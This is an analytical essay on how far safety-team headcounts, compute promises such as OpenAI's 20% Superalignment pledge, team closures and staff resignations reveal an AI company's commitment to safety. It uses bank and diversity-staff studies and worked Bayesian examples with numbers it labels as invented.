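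Compulsory units may work less well than voluntary ones. Kalev and colleagues compared employers that held government contracts, and so had to make someone responsible for affirmative action, with employers that didn't. Full-time diversity staff were associated with a 27% rise in the odds for black men at employers without contracts, but only 10% at employers with contracts. For black women, the figures were 23% and 8%. There was no clear difference for white women. Employers who hire such staff without legal pressure may be more willing to listen to them.

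These problems matter most to a regulator considering whether to require every company to have a safety team. She needs to know whether teams cause better conduct, so the result for compulsory committees should worry her. They matter less to an investor who only wants to predict how a company will behave, because a team can help with prediction without causing anything. In Spence's model of hiring, education doesn't make anyone more productive, but employers can still use it to identify the more productive applicants. Similarly, if good managers are the ones who set up safety teams, outsiders could learn a lot about a company from the fact that it has one, even if the team contributes nothing to safety.

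By the same reasoning, having a unit can count against a company. In the example of the 100 firms, an outsider who learns that a firm has a unit should expect *more* incidents there, because the unit suggests that the firm is careless and has had a scandal. News that the unit has closed would also be bad, because a careless firm's incidents would rise from eight to ten without it.

### How far the results carry over to AI companies

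Researchers could study banks and employers because there was rough agreement on what to measure. Share prices and loan losses show whether a bank took too much risk, and the government collects the same workforce figures from every employer each year. Researchers have no common measure of harm for AI companies.

Counting incidents instead would penalise companies that look for problems. Suppose two companies each have 20 serious failures a year. One has a strong safety team and finds and publishes 15 of them, while the other has no team and finds and publishes three. An analyst who trusted the published counts would conclude that companies with safety teams have five times as many failures. This is less of a problem for banks, because a bank can delay admitting that a loan has gone bad but can't stop its share price from falling.

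Other measures have their own flaws. Researchers could count postponed releases, but a company may postpone a model because it doesn't work and then say it was being careful. Researchers could also run the same tests on every company's models, which would be fairer, but companies can train a model to pass tests they expect. Neither measure would reveal much about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

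The small number of companies is an even more basic limit. Aebi and colleagues had full data on 85 banks, and their margins of error were still dozens of points wide. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they reorganise so often that a researcher would struggle to tell which arrangement was in place when a given decision was made. Statistics on safety teams at those companies are unlikely to settle soon whether the teams change conduct.

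The bank studies may be most relevant where the risks were new. Ellul points out that risk managers rely on past data, and that before the crisis mortgage-backed securities had too short a history to show how they would behave if house prices fell nationwide. Risk managers had to use judgement, and he warns that colleagues can use a risk model's limits as an excuse to discount that judgement. A safety team that fears a new AI model could help someone build a weapon is in the same position. It can't point to past disasters, so managers who want to release the model can say that the evidence is weak.

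The diversity studies are harder to apply to AI companies, because an employer gives up little by promoting more women, while a company that postpones an AI model can lose its lead over a rival. Committees that achieved modest gains might achieve less if each gain required that kind of sacrifice. But AI companies' safety staff often know far more about the dangers than their colleagues do, which might give their advice more weight than a diversity committee's.

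Licensing may be the easiest of these findings to check, because it concerns how people behave inside a single company. After a new safety team arrives, product engineers should run fewer safety tests of their own if the team's presence leads them to relax, and more if they expect the team to examine their work. The company could find out by counting those tests in its records for a few months before and after the team arrived, provided that it hadn't set up the team just after a scandal, when everyone was being careful anyway.

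## What a team's size and budget show: OpenAI's Superalignment team

Outsiders can rarely compare what a company promised its safety team with what the team received, but they partly can for OpenAI's Superalignment team. In July 2023, the company published a figure for the computing power it would give the team. Less than a year later, people who knew the team's work told a reporter that managers had kept turning down its requests for chips. The team grew from about 20 people to about 25 over that period, so someone who tracked only its headcount would have thought it was doing well.

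### The announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that AI systems much smarter than people could lead to human extinction, and admitted that the company had no way to control such systems. It gave a new team four years to solve the main technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The summary at the top of the page said that OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". (Compute is the industry's word for computing power.)

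The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast scale to work out how to control more capable systems. It therefore needed chips more than staff. Leike told Filan (2023) in *24*, an episode of Filan's podcast on AI safety research, that the team had about 20 people, might have 30 by the end of the year, and probably wouldn't exceed 100 within the four years.

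Filan also asked why OpenAI had chosen 20% rather than 5% or 80%. Leike replied that the company wanted a number large enough to show it was serious, but that people might have doubted a much larger one, since OpenAI still had to train leading models. OpenAI therefore chose the figure partly as a signal. Leike added that the team didn't know how much compute it would need and still had a lot to learn about using it well.

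### Refused requests and a divided board

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers who needed more between reviews could request "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

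Kahn doesn't report how often OpenAI refused other teams. The company has since claimed that it could have grown faster with more compute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, so its product teams were presumably short of chips too. If managers turned down half of every team's requests, the refusals would show scarcity more than indifference to safety. But OpenAI had publicly promised resources for this particular work, and that promise meant little if it didn't hold when resources were scarce.

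In November 2023 Sutskever and other members of OpenAI's board voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned after the staff rebelled. Sutskever said he regretted his part, gave up his board seat and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence at OpenAI to win arguments about compute.

Five sources said the shortage got worse after this crisis. Another disputed this, saying the team had trouble getting compute from the start. If the trouble began in November, OpenAI may have meant its July promise and then changed its mind, or the promise may have depended on one well-connected man. If it began in July, the company probably published the figure without a plan for delivering it. The two accounts overlap, though, because a shortage that got worse in November must have existed before then.

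Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, quote his posts on X, where he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for "quite some time". He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the past few months. This is better evidence than the anonymous accounts, because Leike put his name to it and had run the team. He was also criticising a company whose exit agreements, Kahn reports, let it take back the shares of former employees who did so. (Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced that clause and would change it.)

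The company then told the remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described an approach that emphasised testing models under development over theories about controlling later ones. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm rather than keep them isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, gave that explanation some credit but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

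### How much compute OpenAI had promised

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year. Over four years, the effort would get 80 units if OpenAI provided 20 a year. It would get 20 units if OpenAI provided either 5 a year or 1 in each of the first three years and 17 in the last.

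Meanwhile, OpenAI kept buying chips, and its computing capacity roughly tripled each year. The Decoder gives the capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025. If all the company's chips together do 100 units of computing in the first year and the total triples every year after that, they do 2,700 in the fourth. The table shows what share of the total each schedule would use.

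| Year | Units from the whole fleet | 20 units a year | 5 units a year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Even under the most generous of these schedules, OpenAI would be devoting less than 1% of its compute to the problem by the fourth year.

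Many people understood the promise as a share of all OpenAI's compute. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told its newsletter readers that the team came "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include future purchases. In the example, a fifth of the whole fleet every year would total 800 units, 40 times the total from 5 units a year. OpenAI could therefore get credit for promising 800 units while owing only 20. An uncommitted firm could easily make such a promise, so it is weak evidence of commitment, whatever OpenAI intended.

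A promise of a fixed amount of compute also gets easier to keep as the fleet grows. The four years end in July 2027, so if OpenAI may leave most of the compute until last, it hasn't yet broken its word. In the example, it could still provide all 20 units in the final year, using 0.7% of its fleet. OpenAI would have an innocent reason to wait, since the plan called for most of the compute only once the automated researcher existed. But nobody could then hold the company to its promise until the last few months. A firm provides compute in installments, and if it can put off nearly all of them, its promise shows very little about its commitment to safety.

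The percentages are rough. Gigawatts measure electricity, and newer chips do more computing with the same power, so the true shares in later years would probably be lower. But Leike told Filan that "secured" covered chips on order as well as those OpenAI could already use. If half of the 100 units were still on order in July 2023, the fleet would start at 50 and every percentage in the table would double. To provide 20 units in the first year, OpenAI would then have had to give the effort 40% of its working chips, so that reading of the promise is harder to believe.

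### Which work the promise covered

Five US senators (2024) wrote to Altman that July, asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote 20% of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. They left out the words "secured to date", which made the promise sound much bigger. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it would continue to uphold the promise. The senators had asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving a figure.

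OpenAI also said in its letter that it had always intended the commitment for safety work across the company, not for a specific team. Altman said much the same on X, referring to "safety efforts across the entire company" in a post that NDTV reproduced.

The original announcement partly supports him. In the summary, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "this effort", straight after mentioning the new team, but in the main text it dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike told Filan that the 20% was for "this effort", then corrected himself and said it was for the effort of aligning superintelligence. So OpenAI probably never meant the compute for the team alone.

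But company-wide safety is a much broader category than the alignment of superintelligence. The announcement said that the new team's work would be in addition to existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer. Suppose product teams were already using 18 of the 100 units to make a chatbot follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. If that work counts, the company can keep a 20% promise by adding two units of safety work, neither of which has to go to superintelligence.

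### The figure of 1 to 2%

In 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more precise figure in the New Yorker, in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Citing four people who worked on the team or closely with it, they reported that the team had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute.

The 1% to 2% is a share of the company's whole compute, whereas OpenAI had promised a share of what it had secured by July 2023. In the first year of the example the two totals are the same, so 1% to 2% comes to one or two units, far below either 20 or 5. But if the four people were describing a time when the fleet had already grown to 300, the same percentages would come to three to six units, which might just satisfy a promise of 5 a year. The figure is consistent with the claim that the team never got close to 20%, but it isn't enough to show that OpenAI broke the weakest version of its promise.

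The four people may be among the half a dozen who spoke to Kahn. If so, the New Yorker's figure is a more exact version of the same testimony, not separate confirmation. Usage records would settle the matter, but neither article cites any.

A researcher on the team told Farrow and Marantz that most of the team's compute came from the oldest group of machines, which had the worst chips. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, a team with 2% of a company's chips, all of them old, has only about 0.7% of the company's computing power when all the other chips are new. Researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, but the company disputes this.

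Farrow and Marantz add that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she did say that, it supports the lone source who told Kahn that the trouble began at the start. Leike also told Farrow and Marantz, "It was a pretty effective retention tool." OpenAI's own researchers were apparently an important audience for the announcement, and they could find out within months whether the company was keeping its promise, while outsiders had to wait until some of those researchers left.

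### Counting the people

Published headcounts for safety teams have some of the same problems as the 20% figure. They cover different kinds of staff and come from people with very different levels of access.

| When | Whom the count covers | Number | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI's Superalignment team | about 20 | Its co-leader, speaking to Filan |
| July 2023 | People aligning OpenAI's current models | probably over 100 | The same |
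| May 2024 | Superalignment staff after both leaders had resigned | about 25 | Kahn |
| August 2024 | Those left of about 30 OpenAI staff working on long-term safety | about 16 | A former employee, speaking to Goldman |
| Most of 2025 | xAI's AI safety team | 2 or 3 | Two people, speaking to the Washington Post |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI's mission alignment team | 6 or 7 | Platformer and Data Phoenix |

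Leike's account supports saying that OpenAI had either 20 people or well over 100 working on alignment in July 2023. The company's earlier alignment team had two parts, one for current models and one for problems that didn't exist yet. After ChatGPT succeeded, the first part grew into a large project spread over many teams, and the second became Superalignment.

Much of the work on current models used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. Leike said that this makes models much more valuable commercially, so companies are more willing to fund the research. A firm that cared only about sales would hire many of those hundred people anyway. Even without them, the headcount wouldn't reliably show a firm's commitment to safety, because research on future systems can improve products too.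 Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, points out that researchers who worried mainly about future systems devised some of the most effective ways to stop today's models from writing malware or using racist language.

The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 250 are researchers and 25 work on safety. Two years later it has 4,000 employees, 500 researchers and 40 safety staff. The company can truthfully say that its safety team has grown by 60%, and a critic can truthfully say that the team has fallen from 2.5% of employees to 1%. As a share of researchers, safety staff have fallen from 10% to 8%. This is probably the fairest comparison, since most of the other new employees might work in sales or customer support.

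Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence were left, and that the others had given up one by one. Goldman names eight researchers who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike. If Kokotajlo counted all ten among those who left, they account for most of the roughly 14 departures, which makes his estimate plausible.

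Still, he had been gone for four months, and he was counting how many of the original group had stayed, not how many people OpenAI then employed on the problem. Ten replacements would have brought the total to 26. He also said that some former Superalignment staff had joined other teams where they could do similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, but the statement she quotes did not include a different count.

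Losing 14 experienced people in a few months is probably more informative than the total headcount, even if OpenAI replaced them all. They knew how the company handled risk, and many had good prospects elsewhere. Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons, and some may have left for better offers.

### Why papers are a poor substitute

Anyone can count a company's safety papers, even when headcounts are missing, but the count leaves out experiments that a team didn't have the compute to run. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. By then, according to Kahn's sources, managers were refusing the team's requests for chips, and one source said that the lack of compute was holding back its more ambitious ideas.

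Papers also appear long after the decisions that made them possible, so a company could cut its safety research sharply and go on publishing for another year. Leike told Filan in July that the team had recently started studying how a model trained on problems that people can check will behave on problems they can't, a question closely related to the December paper's. That paper therefore reflected choices OpenAI had made before the announcement or soon after it.

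A fall in the number of papers is just as hard to interpret. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, the number of papers could fall while the amount of research stayed the same, and the published papers would be the ones least awkward for the company. The fall would then be a sign that OpenAI had become less open, but it wouldn't show how many people were doing the research.

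### What a size figure has to state

A headcount can inform outsiders only if it comes with a date, a description of the work it covers, and the larger total it belongs to. Whoever publishes it should also state whether it includes people who spend only part of their time on safety. A compute figure needs the same context, plus the period it covers and the type of chip. Its publisher should distinguish what the company promised, what it budgeted, and what the team used.

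The most useful addition would be how much computing time the team asked for. A company might report that from January to June, 40 of its 500 researchers worked mainly on controlling future models, and that they requested 12 million hours on its newest chips and used 9 million, out of 600 million used company-wide. Outsiders could then work out that the team got three-quarters of what it asked for and 1.5% of the total, and check six months later whether either share had fallen. They would need both because a team that expects to be refused may ask for less, as the ethics staff in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews did. OpenAI was already reviewing its compute budget every quarter in 2023, so it probably had most of these numbers.

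## What the closing of a safety team shows

OpenAI refused its Superalignment team's requests for chips, but outsiders learned this only after the company had closed the team. A closure is often the first news of a safety team since its launch, and people tend to treat it as proof that the company cares less about safety than it did. The company usually replies that the work continues elsewhere, which may be true but is hard to check.

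| Team | Closed | People | Company's explanation | What is known of the work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, civic integrity | December 2020 | No reliable count | A larger team could apply its methods more widely | Staff joined the larger team, and leaked documents cover the next few months |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, 7 at the end | More people were doing this work in product teams and a central office | The central office carried on |
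| Meta, Responsible AI (from 2019) | November 2023 | Not published | Staff would be closer to product development | Most joined the generative AI product group |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Not published | It supported the leader's wish to do research outside the industry | Other departments absorbed the staff |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment (from 2024) | Early 2026 | 6 or 7 | Routine reorganisation | Staff moved to other teams, and the leader left the company in July |

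The Microsoft case includes unusually direct evidence of a manager's reasons for cutting a safety team. In October 2022 the company reduced the team to seven people. Platformer later obtained a recording of the meeting, in which John Montgomery, a vice-president, told staff that Microsoft's leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When Microsoft laid off the last seven the following March, it didn't mention this pressure in its public explanation. The recording concerns only one team, however, and Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, so the rush may not have affected all of its safety work equally.

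### Facebook's civic integrity team

Facebook's is the only one of the five closures that outsiders could later check against a large collection of internal documents. Its civic integrity team worked on political misinformation, hate speech and election interference. A month after the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook broke the team up and moved its staff into a larger group.

Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, told the television programme *60 Minutes* in October 2021 that this was when she stopped trusting Facebook to spend what was needed to keep the platform from being dangerous. By then she had copied tens of thousands of pages of documents and passed them to regulators, Congress and journalists. Facebook replied that it had not disbanded the team but had integrated it into a larger one, so that methods developed for elections could also help with problems such as health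 misinformation. OpenAI gave a very similar answer about its Preparedness team almost five years later.

Someone who read about the closure in December 2020 might have concluded that Facebook had become less willing to restrict harmful political content. Some of the documents support this. Facebook had prepared emergency measures for the election, such as limits on groups whose members posted a lot of hate speech. It lifted some of them before a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, then hurriedly restored several that day. Facebook responded that it had always adjusted these measures as the danger changed, that it kept the ones it needed until February, and that the rioters were to blame for the attack.

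Other documents suggest that the trouble began before the closure. BuzzFeed News obtained an internal report on "Stop the Steal", the movement that claimed Donald Trump had won the election. Its authors concluded that Facebook had judged groups and posts one at a time, and so had been slow to recognise a coordinated movement. Facebook removed the first big "Stop the Steal" group on 5 November, four weeks before it closed the civic integrity team, but similar groups kept growing. (A spokesman said that the report was the work of one team among many and not a definitive account.)

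The Wall Street Journal found an even earlier example. Facebook had changed how it ranked posts about politics and health, which reduced the spread of false ones, and some staff wanted to extend the change to other subjects. According to an April 2020 memo, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not want to do so if it would materially reduce the user interactions that Facebook was trying to increase. He took this position while the civic integrity team still existed.

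So an outsider who concluded that Facebook would sometimes put engagement ahead of safety was right, but the closure was a poor guide to when this started. The documents also can't show whether January would have gone better if the team had stayed together. They include only what Haugen chose to copy, and Zuckerberg complained that people were using the leaks selectively to paint a false picture of the company. Facebook said it had 40,000 people working on safety and security, and the documents don't cover most of what those people did.

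### OpenAI in the summer of 2026

OpenAI changed who led its safety work twice within about a month. On 10 July, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems. Stan points out that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

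Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave two reasons for the merger. One was that safety staff would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which would have given them more influence if it happened. The other, which Gizmodo quotes, was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made it harder to coordinate safety work. A critic could take that as an admission that the company was fitting safety around a faster schedule.

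Gizmodo's writer offers a generous interpretation, that a young industry keeps discovering it needs safety checks at different points. He adds that there was no direct evidence for the harsher one, that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products sooner. Under either interpretation, the merger may keep senior managers from hearing about disagreements between research and safety. Separate leaders may take their disagreements to a more senior manager, but one person who runs both can settle them herself. Outsiders would find this effect hard to see.

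The Financial Times report on the Preparedness team followed in August. Both sides agree that OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff, and nobody appeared to have lost a job, according to Constantin. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to Adnkronos. OpenAI says its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all report to Jain.

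It is still disputed whether these people form a Preparedness team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes word for word the statement that Constantin received, so the two articles report a single denial. The statement doesn't include the name of a new head of Preparedness, the number of people on the team, or whether anyone considers the results from all three areas together before a release. Knowing whether anyone does this would be more useful than agreeing on a definition of "team", because a model could be acceptable in each area separately and still be dangerous if someone used its abilities together.

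OpenAI had also divided the work before the dispute began. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of Preparedness in the spring of 2025, and a spokesperson told Obsolete at the time that several teams now shared the work. Candela had taken over in July 2024, when OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to another job. OpenAI announced neither change in leadership. After Candela stepped down, it seems to have had nobody with the title of head of Preparedness for about ten months, until Scandinaro arrived.

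This history supports both sides. If the team survived one long vacancy, OpenAI is right that another doesn't show the team has closed. But if OpenAI had already spread the work across several teams by 2025, Preparedness may have remained a team mainly because it had a single leader, and moving him could have ended it in practice without any announcement.

OpenAI's explanation slightly weakens its denial. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". If only one person had changed jobs, there would have been no restructuring to explain. However, Brockman's words could equally describe the July merger, and CTech was retelling the Financial Times article.

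Sandhini Agarwal also left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). In 2025 she chaired the company's Safety Advisory Group, the committee that oversees these decisions. The chair was meant to rotate every year, so someone else may already have taken over by the time she left. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation.

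In November, OpenAI described its procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before the public can use it. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. A company could run such reviews with or without a Preparedness team, so the description doesn't settle the August dispute. But outsiders can use it to ask more specific questions, such as how many decisions the advisory group reviewed and how often it decided against the people who wanted to proceed.

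### How far a closure should change an outsider's mind

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a closure should change her mind. She needs a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the closure is if the company's priorities have moved away from safety than if they haven't. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers in this section are invented.

Imagine 200 companies with safety teams. Over the past year, safety has become a lower priority at 100 of them and stayed as important as ever at the other 100, so an outsider who knows nothing else about a company should think there is a 50% chance that safety has become a lower priority there. Suppose the chance of closing the safety team is 40% for companies in the first group and 20% for those in the second. Then 40 companies in the first group and 20 in the second close their teams. When the outsider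 hears that a company has closed its team, she should raise her estimate from 50% to 67%, or 40 out of 60. But if she assumed that every closure meant safety had become a lower priority, she would be wrong about a third of the companies that closed their teams.

Suppose the team's leader also resigns and publicly criticises the company. Say the chance of both this and the team's closure is 0.3 if safety became a lower priority and 0.03 if it didn't. With 100 companies in each group, both events would happen at 30 in the first and three in the second, so the probability that safety became a lower priority rises to 30 out of 33, or 91%.

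Of the 40 closures in the first group, 10 happened without a critical resignation, compared with 17 of the 20 in the second. If a team closes and its leader doesn't criticise the company, the probability that priorities fell is therefore 10 out of 27, or 37%, which is lower than the 50% the outsider started with. On these figures, a quiet closure would be mildly reassuring, provided the leader was free to speak.

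The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If the outsider had good reason to think there was only a 10% chance that safety had become a lower priority, the closure alone would raise it to 18%, and the closure together with the critical resignation would raise it to 53%. Two people who agree about how informative a closure is can therefore still disagree about the company afterwards.

The closure of a safety team is weaker evidence of a fall in commitment at a company that reorganises constantly. In the example, routine reorganisation closes 20% of teams whatever the company's priorities. If safety becomes a lower priority, the company also closes a quarter of the remaining teams, for a total of 40%. The table varies the share of teams closed by routine reorganisation and keeps that quarter fixed.

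| Chance that routine reorganisation closes a team | Chance of closure if priorities fell | Likelihood ratio | Probability that priorities fell, given a closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 5.8 | 85% |
| 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 40% | 55% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 60% | 70% | 1.2 | 54% |

Closing a safety team is strong evidence about a company's commitment to safety if the company rarely reorganises, but little evidence if it breaks up most of its teams every year. In the second case, the closure is about as likely whether or not the company is committed to safety.

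OpenAI seems to be nearer the bottom of this table than the top. In about a month in the summer of 2026, its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy all left or gave up their full-time posts, along with the heads of safety and ethics. One of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that OpenAI broke up its robotics team later that year and moved the staff into research and product groups. The company said robotics remained part of its long-term strategy and the change would speed up progress. OpenAI evidently folds teams into research for reasons unrelated to safety.

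Outsiders are right to be a little distrustful when a company says it will continue some work after a reorganisation. The company can sincerely intend to continue and then do very little of the work for years. OpenAI, for example, wound down a robotics effort in 2020 and did not rebuild it until 2024.

Adnkronos argued that OpenAI had closed too many safety teams for the closures to be a coincidence. Counting Preparedness, OpenAI closed four in a little over two years. If each closure independently doubled the odds, four would multiply them by 16 and raise an outsider's probability from 50% to 94%. With the ratio in the last row of the table, four closures would raise it only to 65%. The closures probably aren't independent, because one decision to simplify the company can end several teams.

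The number of closures therefore matters less than whether safety teams close more often than other teams. Suppose a company has closed four of its six safety teams in two years, and ten of its 40 other named teams. If each safety team had the same 25% chance of closing as the other teams, and the closures were independent, the chance of losing four or more would be only about 4%. That would be decent evidence that the company was treating safety differently. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, because hardly anyone keeps a list of the other teams.

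### What a resignation adds

In the invented example, the closure alone doubles the odds, and the leader's resignation and criticism then multiply them by five. The resignation plausibly changes the odds more because the leader herself gives up a salary, unvested shares, and any chance of influencing the next model. She gives up more if managers usually follow her warnings than if they ignore them, and in Spence's model that kind of difference makes a signal credible.

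Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a strong financial reason not to criticize it. It asked them to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms that May, the company dropped them and released most former employees from their promises.

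Exit terms of this kind affect what we can infer from departing staff's silence as well as from their criticism. Suppose that under the old terms, 10% of departing staff would criticise the company if safety had become a lower priority, and 1% would if it hadn't. Suppose also that without the terms, these figures would be 40% and 10%.

| | Likelihood ratio of criticism | Probability that priorities fell after criticism | Probability that priorities fell after silence |
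|---|---|---|---|
| With the old terms | 10 | 91% | 48% |
| Without them | 4 | 80% | 40% |

Under the old terms, few people spoke out and those who did were very convincing, but outsiders learned almost nothing from the others' silence. Without those terms, each critic is a little less convincing, and silence is somewhat reassuring. Anyone comparing resignations before and after May 2024 should also expect more public criticism in the later period, even if OpenAI's conduct stayed the same.

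A critic's sacrifice shows that she is sincere, but not that she is right about the company. Fortune (2024) notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun think fears of AI destroying humanity are overblown. Someone who believes such a disaster is likely may consider any company's precautions inadequate, and a firm that hires many such people will probably have more alarming resignations than a firm that hires none.

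*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February that researchers had publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also said that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. This could be a criticism of Anthropic, but he didn't identify a decision that outsiders could look into.

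In September Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* notes that nobody can test such a prediction. According to NDTV, Coxon left before his equity had vested, so there is little reason to doubt his sincerity. But he could have believed the same thing at the most careful AI company in the world. His resignation is therefore better evidence of how dangerous some insiders think AI is than of how committed Anthropic is to safety.

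When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for artificial general intelligence, according to Obsolete. That statement doesn't distinguish OpenAI from its rivals, but he also complained about OpenAI's own conduct, giving limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team when he left. If it did so because he was leaving, an outsider who treats the closure and the resignation as two separate warnings would be counting some of the evidence twice.

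Some safety leaders leave without criticising anyone. When John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led alignment work there, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, he said a lack of support wasn't why he was leaving and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to alignment research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for researchers, and some may just prefer the job it offers. Still, when people who know both companies keep moving from one to the other, it is reasonable to suspect they think the second treats their work better.

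David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he helped draft its preparedness framework and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. In October 2026 he criticised the company in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

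Robinson complains about culture and argues that specific rules and new laws won't be enough. If he is right, a company could keep its safety teams and follow its written procedures but still be careless because everyone is in a hurry. But a complaint about culture is harder to verify than one about a refused request. Leike's statement that his team was short of compute was specific enough for reporters to ask other people about it.

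Dismissals are harder to interpret than resignations because the company decides when they happen and usually has its own account of the reasons. ABC News reported that in October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what the company called a "breach of trust", after they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

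### Why some changes reach the press and others don't

Journalists are more likely to write about the end of a safety team than about its gradual decline. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven by the end of October 2022, but the news broke only in March 2023, when the company cut the remaining seven.

The fact that a company has kept its safety team should therefore reassure outsiders only slightly. In the example of 200 companies, 60 of the 100 whose priorities fell kept their teams, as did 80 of the other 100. An outsider who sees that a company has kept its team should still think there is a 43% chance that its priorities have fallen. Some of those 60 companies are probably refusing their teams' requests or leaving vacancies unfilled.

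Growth in staffing also gets little attention. In spring 2023, Microsoft said that nearly 350 people were working on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. A year later it reported more than 400, over half of them full time. By its own count, full-time staff grew from about 120 to at least 200 in the year after it closed the team. The categories are broad and nobody outside Microsoft has checked the figures, but someone who knew only about the closure would have assumed that the numbers were falling.

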